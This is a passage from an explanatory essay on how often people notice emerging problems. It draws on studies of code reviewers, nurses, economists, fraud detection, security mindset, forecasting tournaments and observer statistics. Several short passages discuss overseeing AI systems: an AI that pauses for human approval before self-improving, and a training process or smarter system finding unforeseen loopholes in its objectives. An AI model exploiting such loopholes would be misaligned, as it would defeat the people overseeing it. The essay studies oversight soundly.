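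| Code review: two planted flaws, no mention of security | 33 participants, mostly software developers | 3% and 21% | Mainly the password in the error log | Braz and colleagues (2022) |
| The same code, with an instruction to look at security | 41 participants, mostly software developers | 46% and 61% | The same flaw, though far less often | Braz and colleagues (2022) |
| Spreadsheet inspection: eight planted errors | 60 students working alone | 63% | About three errors per person | Panko |
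| Airline flights: 899 real deviations | Crews at three airlines | 18% caught and corrected | Nearly all omitted verifications | Dismukes and Berman |

The rates range from 3% to 65%, so it makes little sense to talk about a single human rate of catching errors. They also can't be used to rank professions, because the tasks were very different. Students did better on a spreadsheet than BMJ reviewers did on a research paper, but the students were checking one page of arithmetic, while the reviewers were checking the design of a clinical trial. Comparisons within a single experiment are more informative. In those, the familiarity of the flaw and the instructions people received changed the result by a factor of two or more.

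All of these rates are well below 0.9, the chance that someone notices a readable sign in the invented five-step example. If that chance were 0.3, roughly the BMJ reviewers' rate, and the other steps stayed the same, the chance of preventing harm would fall from 0.27 to 0.09. Ensuring that someone with authority always acts would then raise it only to 0.15, while ensuring that someone always notices would raise it to 0.30. Noticing may well be the weakest step, then, when there is one observer who gets one look.

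### From errors on a page to trouble in a project

People might do better or worse outside these studies. Nine major errors in one paper is a lot, and people miss more targets when targets are rare, so the measured rates may be too high for everyday work. Volunteers may also be unusually keen. Only 165 of the 522 people who opened the 2022 coding experiment completed it. But the participants were reading a stranger's code with nothing at stake, and developers may pay closer attention to a project they are responsible for.

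It is also unclear whether planted errors are easier to find than real ones. Cole's readers did far worse with real discrepancies than the BMJ reviewers did with planted errors, but Cole and colleagues chose an extreme report, and many of their readers were students. The three scientists who searched for real discrepancies may have done better than the reviewers.

A bigger difference is that none of the material in the planted-error studies changed over time. A reader can go back over a document, and they know when to look because someone has asked them to review it. Someone working in a project that is slowly going wrong gets no such request, and may have no single false statement to find. They do have advantages that a reviewer lacks, such as weeks to become suspicious and a sense of what is normal for that project. A person's score on planted errors is therefore weak evidence of whether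 they would have worried about the baby with mottled skin.

The cockpit observations come closest to this kind of watching. Berman recorded 67 occasions when pilots failed to keep track of the aircraft's state or position. In one case, a crew busy planning a way around bad weather missed a message about the fuel configuration. By Dismukes and Berman's counts, someone corrected 9 of the 67 failures.

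## Why some fields see trouble earlier than others

Experience can teach people to notice trouble early if they soon find out whether their judgments were right. A nurse who suspects that a newborn has an infection usually learns within days. An economist who suspects a coming recession may wait more than a year, and an auditor who overlooks a fraud may never find out. Where feedback is slow or absent, ten years of experience can make people more confident without making them better at noticing trouble.

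### When experience produces skill

Gary Klein's work with nurses and firefighters led him to admire expert intuition. Daniel Kahneman, another psychologist, had spent much of his career showing how intuition goes wrong. While serving in the Israeli army, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell who would do well. Results from the training school showed that his assessments were nearly worthless, but knowing this didn't make him feel less sure.

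Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, describe skilled intuition as recognition. Something in the situation matches a pattern in the expert's memory, much as a person sees that a friend looks tired. People can build up such patterns only if certain signs in their environment reliably go with certain outcomes, and if they can learn those signs through long practice with quick and clear feedback.

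Experts can recognise trouble without being able to name the signs they rely on. When researchers asked neonatal nurses how they recognised infections before the blood tests came back positive, the nurses could not explain it at first. The researchers then went through particular incidents with them and found a range of signs. Some had not yet appeared in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs in adults.

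A regular environment can still be uncertain. Good poker players lose many hands, but their skill shows over time. By contrast, public information doesn't predict the price of a single stock, because if it did, traders would already have acted on it. Someone who has guessed right about a few stocks may still feel as sure as the nurse does. Kahneman and Klein therefore advise judging an intuition by the environment and the person's chance to learn it, not by the person's confidence.

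They drew on *Competence in experts* (1992), in which the psychologist James Shanteau argued that researchers disagreed about experts because they had studied different kinds. Researchers who studied physicists came away impressed, unlike those who studied clinical psychologists. In his review, he found real expertise among livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, soil judges, chess masters, physicists, mathematicians, accountants, grain inspectors, photo interpreters and insurance analysts. He found poor performance among stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, psychiatrists, college admissions officers, court judges, personnel selectors and intelligence analysts.

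Nurses, physicians and auditors were on both lists because they were good at some parts of their work and poor at others. An auditor may judge unpaid customer bills well but signs of fraud badly. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and think it is normal among professionals. Fractionated expertise makes overconfidence likely, since people who succeed at the familiar part of a job tend to take that as evidence of skill at the rest.

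Shanteau also found that experts do better when what they are judging does not change, as with soil and grain. A project that is slowly going wrong does change, so his list of fields where experts perform well probably overstates how well experts notice emerging trouble.

### Feedback that misleads

An early twentieth-century physician was known for regularly predicting which patients on his ward would develop typhoid, but he was giving them the disease himself. He examined their tongues with his fingers before making each prediction and did not wash his hands between patients.

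The psychologist Robin Hogarth used this story to introduce what he called *wicked* learning environments. *The Two Settings of Kind and Wicked Learning Environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) describes these as situations where feedback is poor, misleading or missing. In a *kind* environment, feedback is accurate and plentiful, and it links outcomes directly to the right judgments or actions.

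Feedback can mislead when acting on a prediction changes the outcome. *Is teaching a wicked game* quotes Hogarth's point that a weather forecast does not change the weather, whereas a physician acts on a diagnosis and so changes what happens to the patient. If the patient recovers, the treatment may have worked or the diagnosis may have been wrong. Similarly, an overseer who stops a project on a suspicion may never learn whether anything would have happened. In the sepsis case, the doctor ordered cultures as well as antibiotics, so the staff could check the nurse's suspicion even if the baby got better, but most fields have no equivalent test.

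### Weather, recessions and politics

Weather forecasters learn every day whether their predictions were right. Kahneman and Klein report that forecasters predict temperature and rain more successfully than hail. They get less practice with hail, though it may also be harder to predict for physical reasons.

Economists fare much worse with recessions. In *How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?*, An, Jalles and Loungani (2018) examined forecasts for 63 countries between 1992 and 2014. They counted a recession whenever a country's output fell over a calendar year, which happened in 153 of 1,306 country-years, and checked whether the average private-sector forecast had been for a fall. The last column below shows sensitivity, d′, calculated from their counts.

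| When economists made the forecast | Recessions they forecast, out of 153 | False alarms, out of 1,153 other years | Hit rate | False alarm rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April of the year before | 5 | 8 | 3% | 0.7% | 0.6 |
| October of the year before | 14 | 18 | 9% | 1.6% | 0.8 |
| April of the year itself | 84 | 27 | 55% | 2.3% | 2.1 |
| October of the year itself | 118 | 33 | 77% | 2.9% | 2.6 |

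Economists thus became much better at distinguishing recession years from other years, but mostly after the recession year had begun. Even in October of that year, they missed 35 of the 153 recessions. The International Monetary Fund's forecasts were about as poor.

These counts understate how worried the economists were. A forecaster who sees a one-in-three chance of recession will normally still publish a positive growth figure, because growth remains more likely. Between April and October of the year before a recession, forecasters lowered their figure in 134 of the 153 cases. They tend to lower forecasts in ordinary years too, but the cuts before recessions were larger. Many therefore seem to have noticed a problem but underestimated its size. The October forecasts still overestimated growth by an average of 4.8 percentage points.

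An and colleagues suggest that economists may lack good enough data or models, may lose more by wrongly predicting a recession than they gain by rightly predicting one, or may be slow to accept news. Because economists also missed strong booms, An and colleagues lean somewhat towards a lack of information. Fear of being known for false alarms would not explain missing a boom, but fear of standing out would explain missing both booms and recessions. The San Francisco Fed's *Predicting When the Economy Will Turn* offers some evidence for this second fear, describing research which found that the previous month's consensus strongly influenced individual forecasters.

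Economists also get little practice. The 153 recessions average two or three per country over roughly two decades, so someone who follows one economy has few chances to learn the signs of a coming recession. The causes may also differ from one recession to the next.

Long-range political forecasting looks worse still. Philip Tetlock's 2005 study found that highly educated, experienced experts predicted long-term political events no better than untrained newspaper readers. Later forecasting tournaments with shorter deadlines were more encouraging. Kahneman and Klein conclude that long-range forecasting is impossible because small accidents can change history. They may be right, but they infer this unpredictability partly from the experts' failure, so that failure is weak evidence that unpredictability caused it.

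Experts can also fail to use warning signs that exist in their field. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in medicine and clinical psychology, that compared experts' judgments with those of a statistical rule or similar method. The rule did better in 63 studies, the experts did better in 8, and 65 showed no difference. When signs are weak, people have trouble finding them and apply them inconsistently, while a formula gives the same evidence the same weight every time.

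### The people who warned of the 2008 crisis

After the financial crisis of 2008, many senior bankers and officials claimed that nobody had seen it coming. The economist Dirk Bezemer looked for people who had. He was wary of what he called the stopped clock syndrome, where so many commentators make predictions that somebody will be right by luck.

Bezemer (2009), in *No One Saw This Coming*, included only people who had themselves publicly predicted a recession, not just a fall in house prices, and who had explained their reasoning and given some timing. Twelve people qualified, including professors, investors, a newsletter writer and a graduate student. One of them, the British commentator Fred Harrison, predicted in 2005 that the property market would turn at the end of 2007 or in early 2008.

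The criteria rule out many lucky guesses, but they are looser than they sound. Kurt Richebächer, an investment newsletter writer, qualified with a series of warnings about the American economy that began in 2001, when he expected the housing bubble to burst "in the foreseeable future." A reader who acted on that warning in 2001 would have waited years for it to burst. Bezemer also searched for people whose predictions had come true, so his count doesn't show how often economists were right or how often the twelve raised false alarms.

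He argues that the twelve were not just lucky, because they reasoned alike. Lucky guessers should have different reasons, but these analysts all paid attention to debt and to the difference between financial wealth and real assets. The argument would be stronger if he had also checked people who wrongly predicted crises at other times. If those people worried about debt just as much, the shared theory would be little help in telling who was going to be right.

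Still, his comparison plausibly explains why others missed the signs. Some of the twelve used models that track what households, companies and governments own and owe. In those models, fast-growing household debt is a sign of trouble. The standard models at central banks and international bodies left out those balance sheets, so an economist using them could see the same debt figures and have no particular reason to worry, much as the trainee nurse saw the falling temperature and turned up the heat.

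### Who notices fraud

In corporate fraud, by contrast, the people responsible try to hide the signs. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2007 draft) examined frauds reported at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. It found that employees exposed 19% of them, industry regulators 16%, auditors and the media 14% each, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American financial markets, only 6%.

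Before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a 2002 law that tightened auditing and corporate governance, people with an explicit duty to look for fraud found about 35% of the cases. Afterwards, they found slightly more than half. The law may have helped, but it followed a wave of scandals that gave auditors and regulators other reasons to look harder.

More recent figures come from *Occupational Fraud 2026*, a report by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners based on a survey of its members. It covers 2,402 cases they investigated in which people defrauded their own employers. Tips led to the discovery of 43% of the cases, internal audits 15% and management reviews 13%. External audits uncovered no more than 3%, although outside firms audited the financial statements of 83% of the victim organisations. Employees supplied 55% of the tips, so their tips led to the discovery of roughly a quarter of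 all the cases.

Competent external auditors could still get this result, since they visit periodically and mainly check whether the accounts as a whole are sound. The median loss of $104,000 could easily be too small to affect that judgment in a large company. Colleagues are present every day and may notice an invoice from a supplier nobody has heard of.

A typical fraud lasted 12 months before anyone detected it, and ACFE reports that 84% of fraudsters had shown at least one behavioural warning sign. That suggests there was often something to notice. But investigators identified these signs after they knew who the fraudster was, and the figure leaves out honest employees who behave the same way.

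All these percentages describe frauds that somebody eventually found. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) estimates how many stay hidden, using the collapse of Arthur Andersen, which audited the energy company Enron. When Enron's accounting scandal broke in late 2001, all of Andersen's clients came under suspicion. They had to find new auditors, who had strong reasons to examine the old accounts carefully, and journalists and investors were looking for the next scandal.

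The calculation compares frauds that had begun before the scandal. Suppose a share F of companies was committing fraud, both among Andersen's clients and elsewhere. If the chance of exposure was q at ordinary companies and s at Andersen's former clients, then

exposed share elsewhere ÷ exposed share at former Andersen clients = (F × q) ÷ (F × s) = q ÷ s

The unknown F cancels out. The ratio equals q, the normal chance of exposure, if the extra scrutiny exposed every fraud (s = 1), and is higher than q if it missed some. Dyck and colleagues estimate the ratio at 0.33, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 0.45. They therefore conclude that people normally expose at most about a third of corporate frauds, and that about 10% of large American public companies commit securities fraud in an average year.

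The method assumes that Andersen's clients were no more dishonest than other companies, which earlier accounting research supports. It is harder to rule out false alarms, because the cases are allegations, which companies usually settle before a court decides whether anyone intended to deceive. Suspicious observers may have accused Andersen's former clients of things they would have let pass at other companies. Dyck and colleagues removed dismissed lawsuits and small settlements from one of their main measures, which reduces this risk but doesn't eliminate it. If some of the extra exposures were false alarms, the normal detection rate is higher than a third.

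### What to expect when the worst failures have not happened

The fields differ in how quickly feedback arrives, how regular events are, how visible the signs are and how much people are rewarded for looking. Comparing nurses with economists cannot separate these causes, because nurses have several of these advantages at once. Comparisons within a field are more useful. Economists went from forecasting 3% of recessions to 77% as the signs became more visible. Around three times as much alleged fraud came to light at Andersen's former clients as at other companies, and the main difference was how hard people were looking. Speed of feedback and regularity are harder to separate. Forecasters who predict rain better than hail may have had more practice with rain, or rain may follow more regular patterns.

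In a young technical field, engineers get fast feedback on everyday faults but none on kinds of disaster that have not happened yet. Their skill is therefore likely to be fractionated, meaning uneven across tasks. They may be excellent at noticing that a program is about to crash and feel equally confident that they would notice the start of something worse, though that ability is untested.

A record without disasters is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If each of n systems has the same independent chance p of causing a disaster, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)ⁿ, which stays above 5% as long as p is below about 3/n. A record of 100 systems without a disaster is therefore compatible with a risk of nearly 3% per system. The true risk could also rise as the systems become more powerful. Statistical rules outperform people when signs are weak, but they are not much help here because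 building one requires a body of similar past cases.

The value of the engineers' everyday skill depends on whether serious failures start out looking like ordinary ones. If they do, people who have dealt with hundreds of small faults will have learned many of the right signs. Otherwise, the engineers are more like the experienced firefighters in Kahneman and Klein's example, who are in a skyscraper where the heat shielding around the structural supports has suffered unexpected damage. The firefighters know fires well but have had no chance to learn how that building will behave.

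Klein is more hopeful than Kahneman that people can notice failures they have not seen before. He regards the ability to see that a situation is abnormal as a mark of expertise, and this ability is enough to detect a problem without diagnosing it. But observers need a stable sense of what is normal. Where every new system behaves differently from the last, engineers will meet many surprises, most of them harmless, and so will have good reason to explain away the next one.

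The fraud figures suggest that staff who work with a system every day, and perhaps its users, will often notice trouble before an occasional outside inspector does. They also suggest that an organisation can improve detection fairly quickly by rewarding people for looking. Only 14% of the organisations in ACFE's cases offered rewards to whistleblowers. However, the people who searched the accounts of Andersen's former clients knew what accounting fraud looked like and had just seen Enron collapse. In a young field, extra scrutiny should find more of the failures people already recognise, but it may be much less effective at finding a kind that nobody has seen.

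## Whether the ability is rare and whether it can be taught

When the worst failures have not happened yet, nobody has had a chance to learn their signs, so somebody has to imagine the failures. Imagining a failure is different from detecting one, but someone who has already imagined it has a frame for interpreting the first signs. The trainee nurse in the sepsis case lacked such a frame. People in computer security have long argued about whether this kind of foresight is a rare talent.

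### The security mindset

In *The Security Mindset*, a 2008 essay on his blog, the cryptographer Bruce Schneier contrasts engineers, who think about how to make things work, with security professionals, who think about how someone could make them fail. His example is a toy ant farm he once opened with a friend. Instead of ants, the box held a card on which the buyer wrote an address for the company to post them to. The friend was surprised that ants could come by post, but Schneier was more interested that the company would send live ants to anyone he named.

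Schneier speculated that this habit is much harder to teach than cryptography, but he praised a University of Washington course in which Tadayoshi Kohno was trying to teach it. Kohno's students practised by reviewing the security of everyday things on a blog, whose purpose he explains in *How to think like a security professional*. One student noticed that a car dealership had returned her car after she gave only her surname.

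In *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), a fictional dialogue published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Eliezer Yudkowsky divides security mindset into two parts. The first, *ordinary paranoia*, is imagining attacks and blocking them. The second, deeper part is distrusting the assumptions behind one's own belief that a system is safe.

His main example is a computer that stores users' passwords in a file. An ordinary paranoid imagines a thief reading the file, so they encrypt it and hide the key elsewhere on the disk. Hiding seven keys in seven places would add little, because a thief who can read the whole disk will probably get them all. Someone with the deeper skill is uneasy about assuming that nobody can read the disk, so they look for a design that doesn't depend on it. The computer can instead store a *hash* of each password, the result of a calculation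 that is easy to do but very hard to reverse. When a user logs in, the computer repeats the calculation and compares the results, so it never has to store the password.

Yudkowsky applies the same reasoning to an AI system that might improve itself while nobody is watching. He would have the system stop once it has improved by more than a set amount and wait for a programmer to approve the change, rather than rely on an operator to see the improvement and press a button in time. On this view, people with the deepest form of the skill are valuable partly because they design systems whose safety depends less on anyone noticing problems.

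Yudkowsky's dialogue also raises the objection that he has stolen Schneier's term for his own idea. He replies that security professionals already think this way, and gives the example of companies that sent emails from addresses at donotreply.com, a domain they did not own, assuming that any replies would go nowhere. Someone registered the domain and received messages containing bank details and information about military bases in Iraq. *The Security Mindset and "Harmless Failures"*, by the computer scientist Ed Felten, discusses such cases and advises engineers to remove even failures that look harmless. So security professionals already had this habit, but Yudkowsky added the division into two skills and the suggestion that many people may be unable to learn the second.

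In *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone, Yudkowsky writes that he noticed these dangers without anyone arguing him into it, and that he does not know how to train others to do the same. Nobody else had written such a list, which he takes as a sign that nobody else could. But others may have noticed the dangers and not spoken up, and Yudkowsky concedes that some may have had the knowledge without being able to write it up. Researchers also disagree about which dangers on his list are real, so nobody can yet measure his hit rate or false alarm rate.

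### Who can tell who has the skill?

If the skill is rare, an organisation has to find the people who have it. In a sequel to the dialogue, *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve* (2017), an investor worries about a company building drones that will buy and sell goods in poor countries. When she asks the head of the project whether someone might trick the drones into giving away money, he answers that of course nobody will program them to do that. He is picturing the system working as he intends. The investor proposes appointing an expert adviser, but the security professional doubts that people without the skill could choose one, because they would probably pick someone who talks impressively about risk and then believe the problem was solved.

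Rarity makes this selection problem worse. When few applicants have the skill, most of those who pass an interview can lack it, just as most flagged mammograms are false alarms because few of the people screened have cancer. If, hypothetically, one applicant in 100 has the skill and an interviewer is as accurate as the radiologists in the clinic, only about 3% of the applicants who pass will have it. Among applicants who pass four such interviews, about 60% would have it if the interviewers' errors were independent. Assuming independence is optimistic, since an applicant who can bluff one interviewer can probably bluff four.

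As evidence that the problem is real, Yudkowsky points to websites that demand a capital letter, a digit and a punctuation mark in every password. He thinks such rules impress customers and investors but do little for security, which suggests that nobody involved could recognise a real expert. Readers commented that checking for a digit is much easier than measuring how hard a password is to guess, and that a company may gain little from doing better. One who had worked in fraud prevention wrote that companies see their losses as a tiny fraction of their costs. Bad security may therefore reflect what a company is willing to pay for rather than an inability to recognise experts.

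The problem is smaller when people can demonstrate the flaws they find. Mr Topaz might never think of a way to cheat his drones, but he could watch an outsider take money from one. A reader of the sequel suggested opening a test version to the public and paying people to break it. Another replied that companies with such schemes often refuse to pay for flaws that the person in charge considers unimportant. So a manager's judgment still matters when a flaw is subtle or its consequences lie in the future.

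Organisations can also learn to judge experts. Another comment describes a large medical-equipment company that made one of its own managers head of security and sent him to training courses and hacker conferences. After some years, he could assess consultants' work and hire good people. A second company did the same, but its security staff eventually left because they had too little influence. These anecdotes come from one anonymous reader, but they suggest a way to solve the selection problem. It takes years and depends on making mistakes that the organisation can survive.

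Yudkowsky writes in *AGI Ruin* that most funders cannot tell good AI safety work from bad, and that he would have more hope in promising large rewards to be paid to anyone who has already produced good work. Funders would then not have to predict who will succeed, but someone would still have to recognise success.

### Learning by breaking things

Some people say that they acquired the mindset through practice. One reader, who had believed that other people were too lazy to use it, later realised having learned it during an internship. The trainers showed the interns a code that seemed very hard to break, broke it by attacking its hidden assumptions, and then had the interns break things together. The reader guessed that nobody had failed the internship, but that the organisers had probably selected people likely to do well. The story shows that some people can learn the skill quickly, but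 we can't tell from it how many can.

Another reader, commenting on *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia*, reported that exam scores in a computer-security class they had taken formed a single peak. The reader argued that there should have been two peaks if people either had the ability or lacked it. This is weak evidence against a sharp divide, though an exam may not test the relevant skill. It also does not show that the skill is common, since very tall people are rare even though heights form a single peak.

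Adam Shostack, a specialist in finding security flaws at the design stage, thinks people can learn security analysis but that the usual advice to engineers, to think like an attacker, is useless. In *Think Like An Attacker?*, he compares it with telling them to think like a professional chef, when most people have no idea how a chef plans a menu or gets a hundred dinners out in an hour. In *The Discipline of "think like an attacker"* (2008), he adds that the best analysts have both talent and practice.

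Yudkowsky writes that talent "vastly benefits from training and practice", and his first dialogue ends with an exercise in which the learner writes down why they believe a system is safe, using only neutral facts. "The password is too hard to guess" does not qualify, because "too hard" expresses a hope. A better version is that every password has at least 50 bits of entropy and no attacker can make more than a trillion guesses. If 50 bits means 2⁵⁰ equally likely passwords, a trillion guesses have about a 1 in 1,100 chance of finding the right one.

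The learner then asks why anyone should believe the limit of a trillion guesses. In the dialogue, the limit assumes that the system allows one guess per second on each connection and that the attacker uses fewer than 300,000 connections for less than a month, which keeps the total below 800 billion. Yudkowsky says he is only "wildly guessing" that the exercise trains the deeper skill. Even if it doesn't, the exercise would help an overseer, because a sudden rise to 500,000 connections would contradict a written assumption instead of just looking odd.

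### What studies of security professionals show

There is little direct evidence about the mindset. For *The security mindset* (2023), Schoenmakers, Greene and colleagues interviewed 21 professionals who strongly identified as having it. The interviews suggested three connected activities: monitoring for anomalies, investigating them and evaluating whether the flaws they find matter. These activities develop in different ways, so a course might improve one without improving the others. But the researchers did not test whether their interviewees were better than other people at finding flaws.

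Someone who monitors for everything may notice problems only because they suspect them readily, as may be true of the people who predicted the 2008 crisis. Investigating and evaluating those suspicions could help them better distinguish real problems from false alarms.

Practice also seems to direct people's attention to particular places. The security testers interviewed for *Understanding Hackers' Work* (2023) said their intuition came from earlier assignments and from learning how each application behaves. They often looked for a vulnerability because they had recently read about it. The study warns that testers may find flaws in the areas they focus on but miss many in areas they habitually ignore.

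Specific knowledge may matter more than years in the job. *The Effect of Security Education and Expertise on Security Assessments* (2018) compared students and professionals assessing software vulnerabilities, and found that experienced security professionals had no clear advantage over students specialising in security. But the task was well defined and somebody had already found the vulnerabilities, so it poorly tests whether people notice a flaw nobody has mentioned. Braz and colleagues tested programmers on unannounced flaws. They recommend that training give more attention to flaws without a well-known attack, since those were the ones programmers tended to miss.

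Some machine-learning researchers doubt that any of this carries over to AI. If a security product blocks 99% of attacks, attackers will study it and find the rest. These researchers argue that a method that gives an AI system good values 99% of the time does not get worse in this way, because training involves no adversary looking for its failures. Yudkowsky answers that the danger comes from *optimisation*, a search that favours particular outcomes, whether or not an enemy directs it. Arbital's *AI safety mindset* adds that a system smarter than its designers may find unforeseen ways to optimise whatever it is optimising.

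A training process can find loopholes in its instructions without any intent, which is a good reason to look for them. But a person trained to expect an intelligent attacker may raise many false alarms where there is no attacker. Skill at breaking into computers is therefore only modest evidence that someone will foresee failures in AI.

### Forecasters with a score

The best measurements of how much people differ in foresight come from forecasts of world politics. Between 2011 and 2015, a research agency of the American intelligence services ran a forecasting tournament. The Good Judgment Project, led by Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, recruited thousands of volunteers for it. The volunteers gave probabilities for events such as elections and conflicts, usually no more than a year ahead.

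The organisers used the *Brier score*, which in its simplest form is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if not. Someone who gives an event an 80% chance scores 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and over many questions a forecaster cannot get a good score by always predicting disaster.

Some forecasters were consistently better than others. *Superforecasting* (Tetlock and Gardner, 2015) reports a correlation of about 0.65 between forecasters' results in one year and the next, so someone who did much better than the others one year kept, on average, about two-thirds of that lead. Roughly 70% of the top 2%, whom the project called superforecasters, kept that status the following year, compared with about 2% expected by chance. However, the project had placed them in elite teams, which improved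 their forecasts, so not all of this persistence was due to individual talent.

*Developing Expert Political Judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) reports that a training course lasting less than an hour improved Brier scores by 6% to 11% compared with untrained forecasters, in each of four years. Among other things, the course taught people to start from how often similar events had happened before. Cognitive ability and practice made largely separate contributions to accuracy.

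The tournament also shows how to get around the selection problem. Its organisers could identify good forecasters by adding up their scores instead of judging their political insight in interviews. But this required many questions that resolved within months, and such questions are scarce for disasters that have never happened. The organisers also wrote the questions themselves, so the scores did not test who would first realise that a war was possible, and people who are good at estimating how likely a given war is may not be good at that.

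### Imagining that the project has failed

Gary Klein's *premortem* gets a team to ask that kind of question. Before a project starts, the leader tells the team to imagine that it has failed badly. Everyone writes down reasons for the failure on their own, and the leader collects them. In the *Harvard Business Review* article *Performing a Project Premortem*, Klein (2007) wrote that *prospective hindsight*, or imagining that an event has already happened, makes people 30% better at correctly identifying reasons for future outcomes.

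The experiment behind that figure, reported in *Back to the Future* (Mitchell, Russo and Pennington, 1989), supports a weaker claim. Participants explained events set in the past or the future. They gave more reasons when told that the outcome was certain, but whether the event was set in the past or the future made little difference. The experimenters did not check whether the reasons were correct, so the extra ones could have been false alarms.

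Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) tested the premortem by asking 178 people to judge a plan for handling a flu epidemic. Those who did a premortem lost more confidence in the plan than those who simply criticised it or listed its advantages and drawbacks. That would help an overconfident team, but the result may show only that a premortem makes people more willing to expect failure, not that it helps them tell bad plans from good ones. A premortem takes little enough effort to be worth doing anyway, especially if the team turns each plausible reason for failure into a warning sign that somebody will watch for.

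### Talent, practice or prompting?

Prompting has the largest measured effect on finding flaws. Telling the code reviewers to look at security helped them far more than training helped the BMJ's peer reviewers. The two groups did different tasks, but a prompt is also much cheaper than a course, so an organisation should try prompting first.

People still need study and practice to gain the knowledge that a prompt relies on. Talent matters too, since the differences between the forecasters lasted from year to year. Yudkowsky is probably right that some people are much better than others at foreseeing trouble, but the evidence doesn't support treating the ability as something people either have or lack. His claim that he cannot train it is weak evidence that nobody can.

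The hardest part of his claim to test is about people who notice a danger when nobody has asked them to look. The code reviewers who received no instruction come closest to this situation, but they were still reviewing code for errors. To measure unprompted noticing, researchers could give people several weeks of records from real projects, only some of which later failed, and tell them the records are for a different task. They could then record who raised concerns, about which projects, and whether training changed the results.

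## Whether more observers catch more problems

An organisation that can't find exceptional observers can try using more ordinary ones. If each of n people independently has a chance p of noticing a problem, the chance that at least one of them notices it is

P(at least one notices) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If n people each independently notice a problem with probability p, the chance that all of them miss it is (1 − p)^n. If p is 0.3, roughly the rate at which the BMJ's reviewers caught major errors, at least one person notices the problem 83% of the time in a group of five and 97% of the time in a group of ten. Real groups usually fall short of these figures, which would make a fairly small group of mediocre observers close to perfect.

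### Five evaluators

*A Mathematical Model of the Finding of Usability Problems* (Nielsen and Landauer, 1993) fitted this formula to 11 studies that looked for confusing or awkward features in software and telephone systems. In five studies, researchers watched users attempt tasks. In the other six, evaluators inspected the design. The value of p ranged from 0.12 to 0.58 and averaged 0.31. At that average, five people would find 1 − 0.69⁵, or about 84%, of the problems.

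The formula fitted the data well, but Nielsen and Landauer had to estimate the total number of problems from the same data. Tests of one office software package with 15 users revealed 145 problems, 76 of which appeared in only one user's test. The model's estimate of the total was 166. When more than half of the known problems have appeared only once, many others may well not have appeared at all.

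Designers later turned the result into a rule of thumb that five users are enough. MeasuringU's *Will Five Users Really Find 85% Of All Usability Problems?* gives a more careful version, in which five users reveal about 85% of the problems that affect at least 31% of users. Five users reveal a much smaller share of rarer problems.

The formula also leaves out false alarms, which accumulate as observers are added if a single flag is enough to raise an alarm. Five independent readers with the hit and false alarm rates of Evans and colleagues' clinic (70% and 20%) would catch 99.8% of cancers, but at least one of them would flag 67% of the healthy cases. If three of the five had to agree, they would catch 84% of cancers and flag only 6% of healthy cases, which is better than a single reader on both measures. However, a majority rule ignores any concern that only one person has, and a subtle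 problem may worry only one person at first.

### Problems that are hard for everyone

The formula assumes that all problems are equally easy to notice. Suppose instead that half of a project's problems are obvious, with p = 0.60, and half are subtle, with p = 0.02. The average p is still 0.31, but the result is very different.

| Observers | Found if every problem has p = 0.31 | Obvious half found | Subtle half found | Found overall in the mixed project |
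|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 60% | 2% | 31% |
| 2 | 52% | 84% | 4% | 44% |
| 5 | 84% | 99% | 10% | 54% |
| 15 | Over 99% | Over 99% | 26% | 63% |
| 50 | Over 99% | Over 99% | 64% | 82% |

In the mixed project, five observers find nearly all of the obvious problems but only a tenth of the subtle ones. Finding 84% of all the problems would take nearly 60 observers instead of five.

The team may not realise how much it is missing. Nielsen and Landauer suggest estimating the number of remaining problems from how much the observers' findings overlap. If one observer finds F₁ problems on average and a pair finds F₂ between them, then

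p = 2 − F₂ ÷ F₁ and total problems = F₁ ÷ p

If the mixed project has 100 problems, F₁ is 31 and F₂ is about 44. The formulas then give p = 0.58 and an estimated total of 53 problems. The team would think it had about nine left to find, when it had about 56. The estimate is too low because the two observers keep finding the same obvious problems, and the formulas give a lower total when findings overlap more.

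Nielsen and Landauer cite evidence that severe usability problems are easier to find than minor ones, so the missed half might not matter much. That is plausible when severe problems visibly stop people from using the software. It is less reassuring when serious faults can stay hidden, as the xz backdoor did.

*Dependence* is the tendency of observers to miss the same problems, so that a second observer catches fewer additional problems than expected. It can arise even if the observers never meet. In the mixed project, an observer misses 69% of problems on average. But a problem that one observer has already missed is probably one of the subtle ones, so the next observer has an 81% chance of missing it too.

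Littlewood, Popov and colleagues studied the same effect in methods for finding software faults. They showed that the benefit of combining methods depends on how good each one is and how much their misses overlap. The overlap can be unusually small. Suppose the mixed project pairs one of its observers with someone who has the opposite strengths, and who catches 60% of the problems that are subtle to the first and 2% of those that are obvious to the first. Together they catch 61% of all the problems, which is more than five observers of the original kind would catch. An organisation with some choice of observers should therefore look for someone who works differently from those it already has, even if that person's overall score is no better.

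### When one person checks another

Observers can also influence each other directly. Engineers who calculate the risk of nuclear accidents have to allow for this, since a second operator probably won't catch the first one's mistakes as reliably as a stranger would. The standard formulas come from a 1983 handbook by Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann. They use N, the chance that the second checker would miss an error when working independently, to calculate the chance that the second checker misses it when the first already has. The table shows the results for two checkers who would each miss 10% of errors on their own.

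| Level of dependence | Formula | Chance that the second misses what the first missed | Errors that get past both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | N | 10% | 1.0% |
| Low | (1 + 19N)/20 | 14.5% | 1.5% |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N)/7 | 23% | 2.3% |
| High | (1 + N)/2 | 55% | 5.5% |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 10% |

With high dependence, the second checker cuts missed errors by a little under half, rather than the 90% expected if the checkers were independent. Dependence matters even more when the checkers are good. If each misses only 1% of errors, both are about 50 times as likely to miss the same error under high dependence as under independence.

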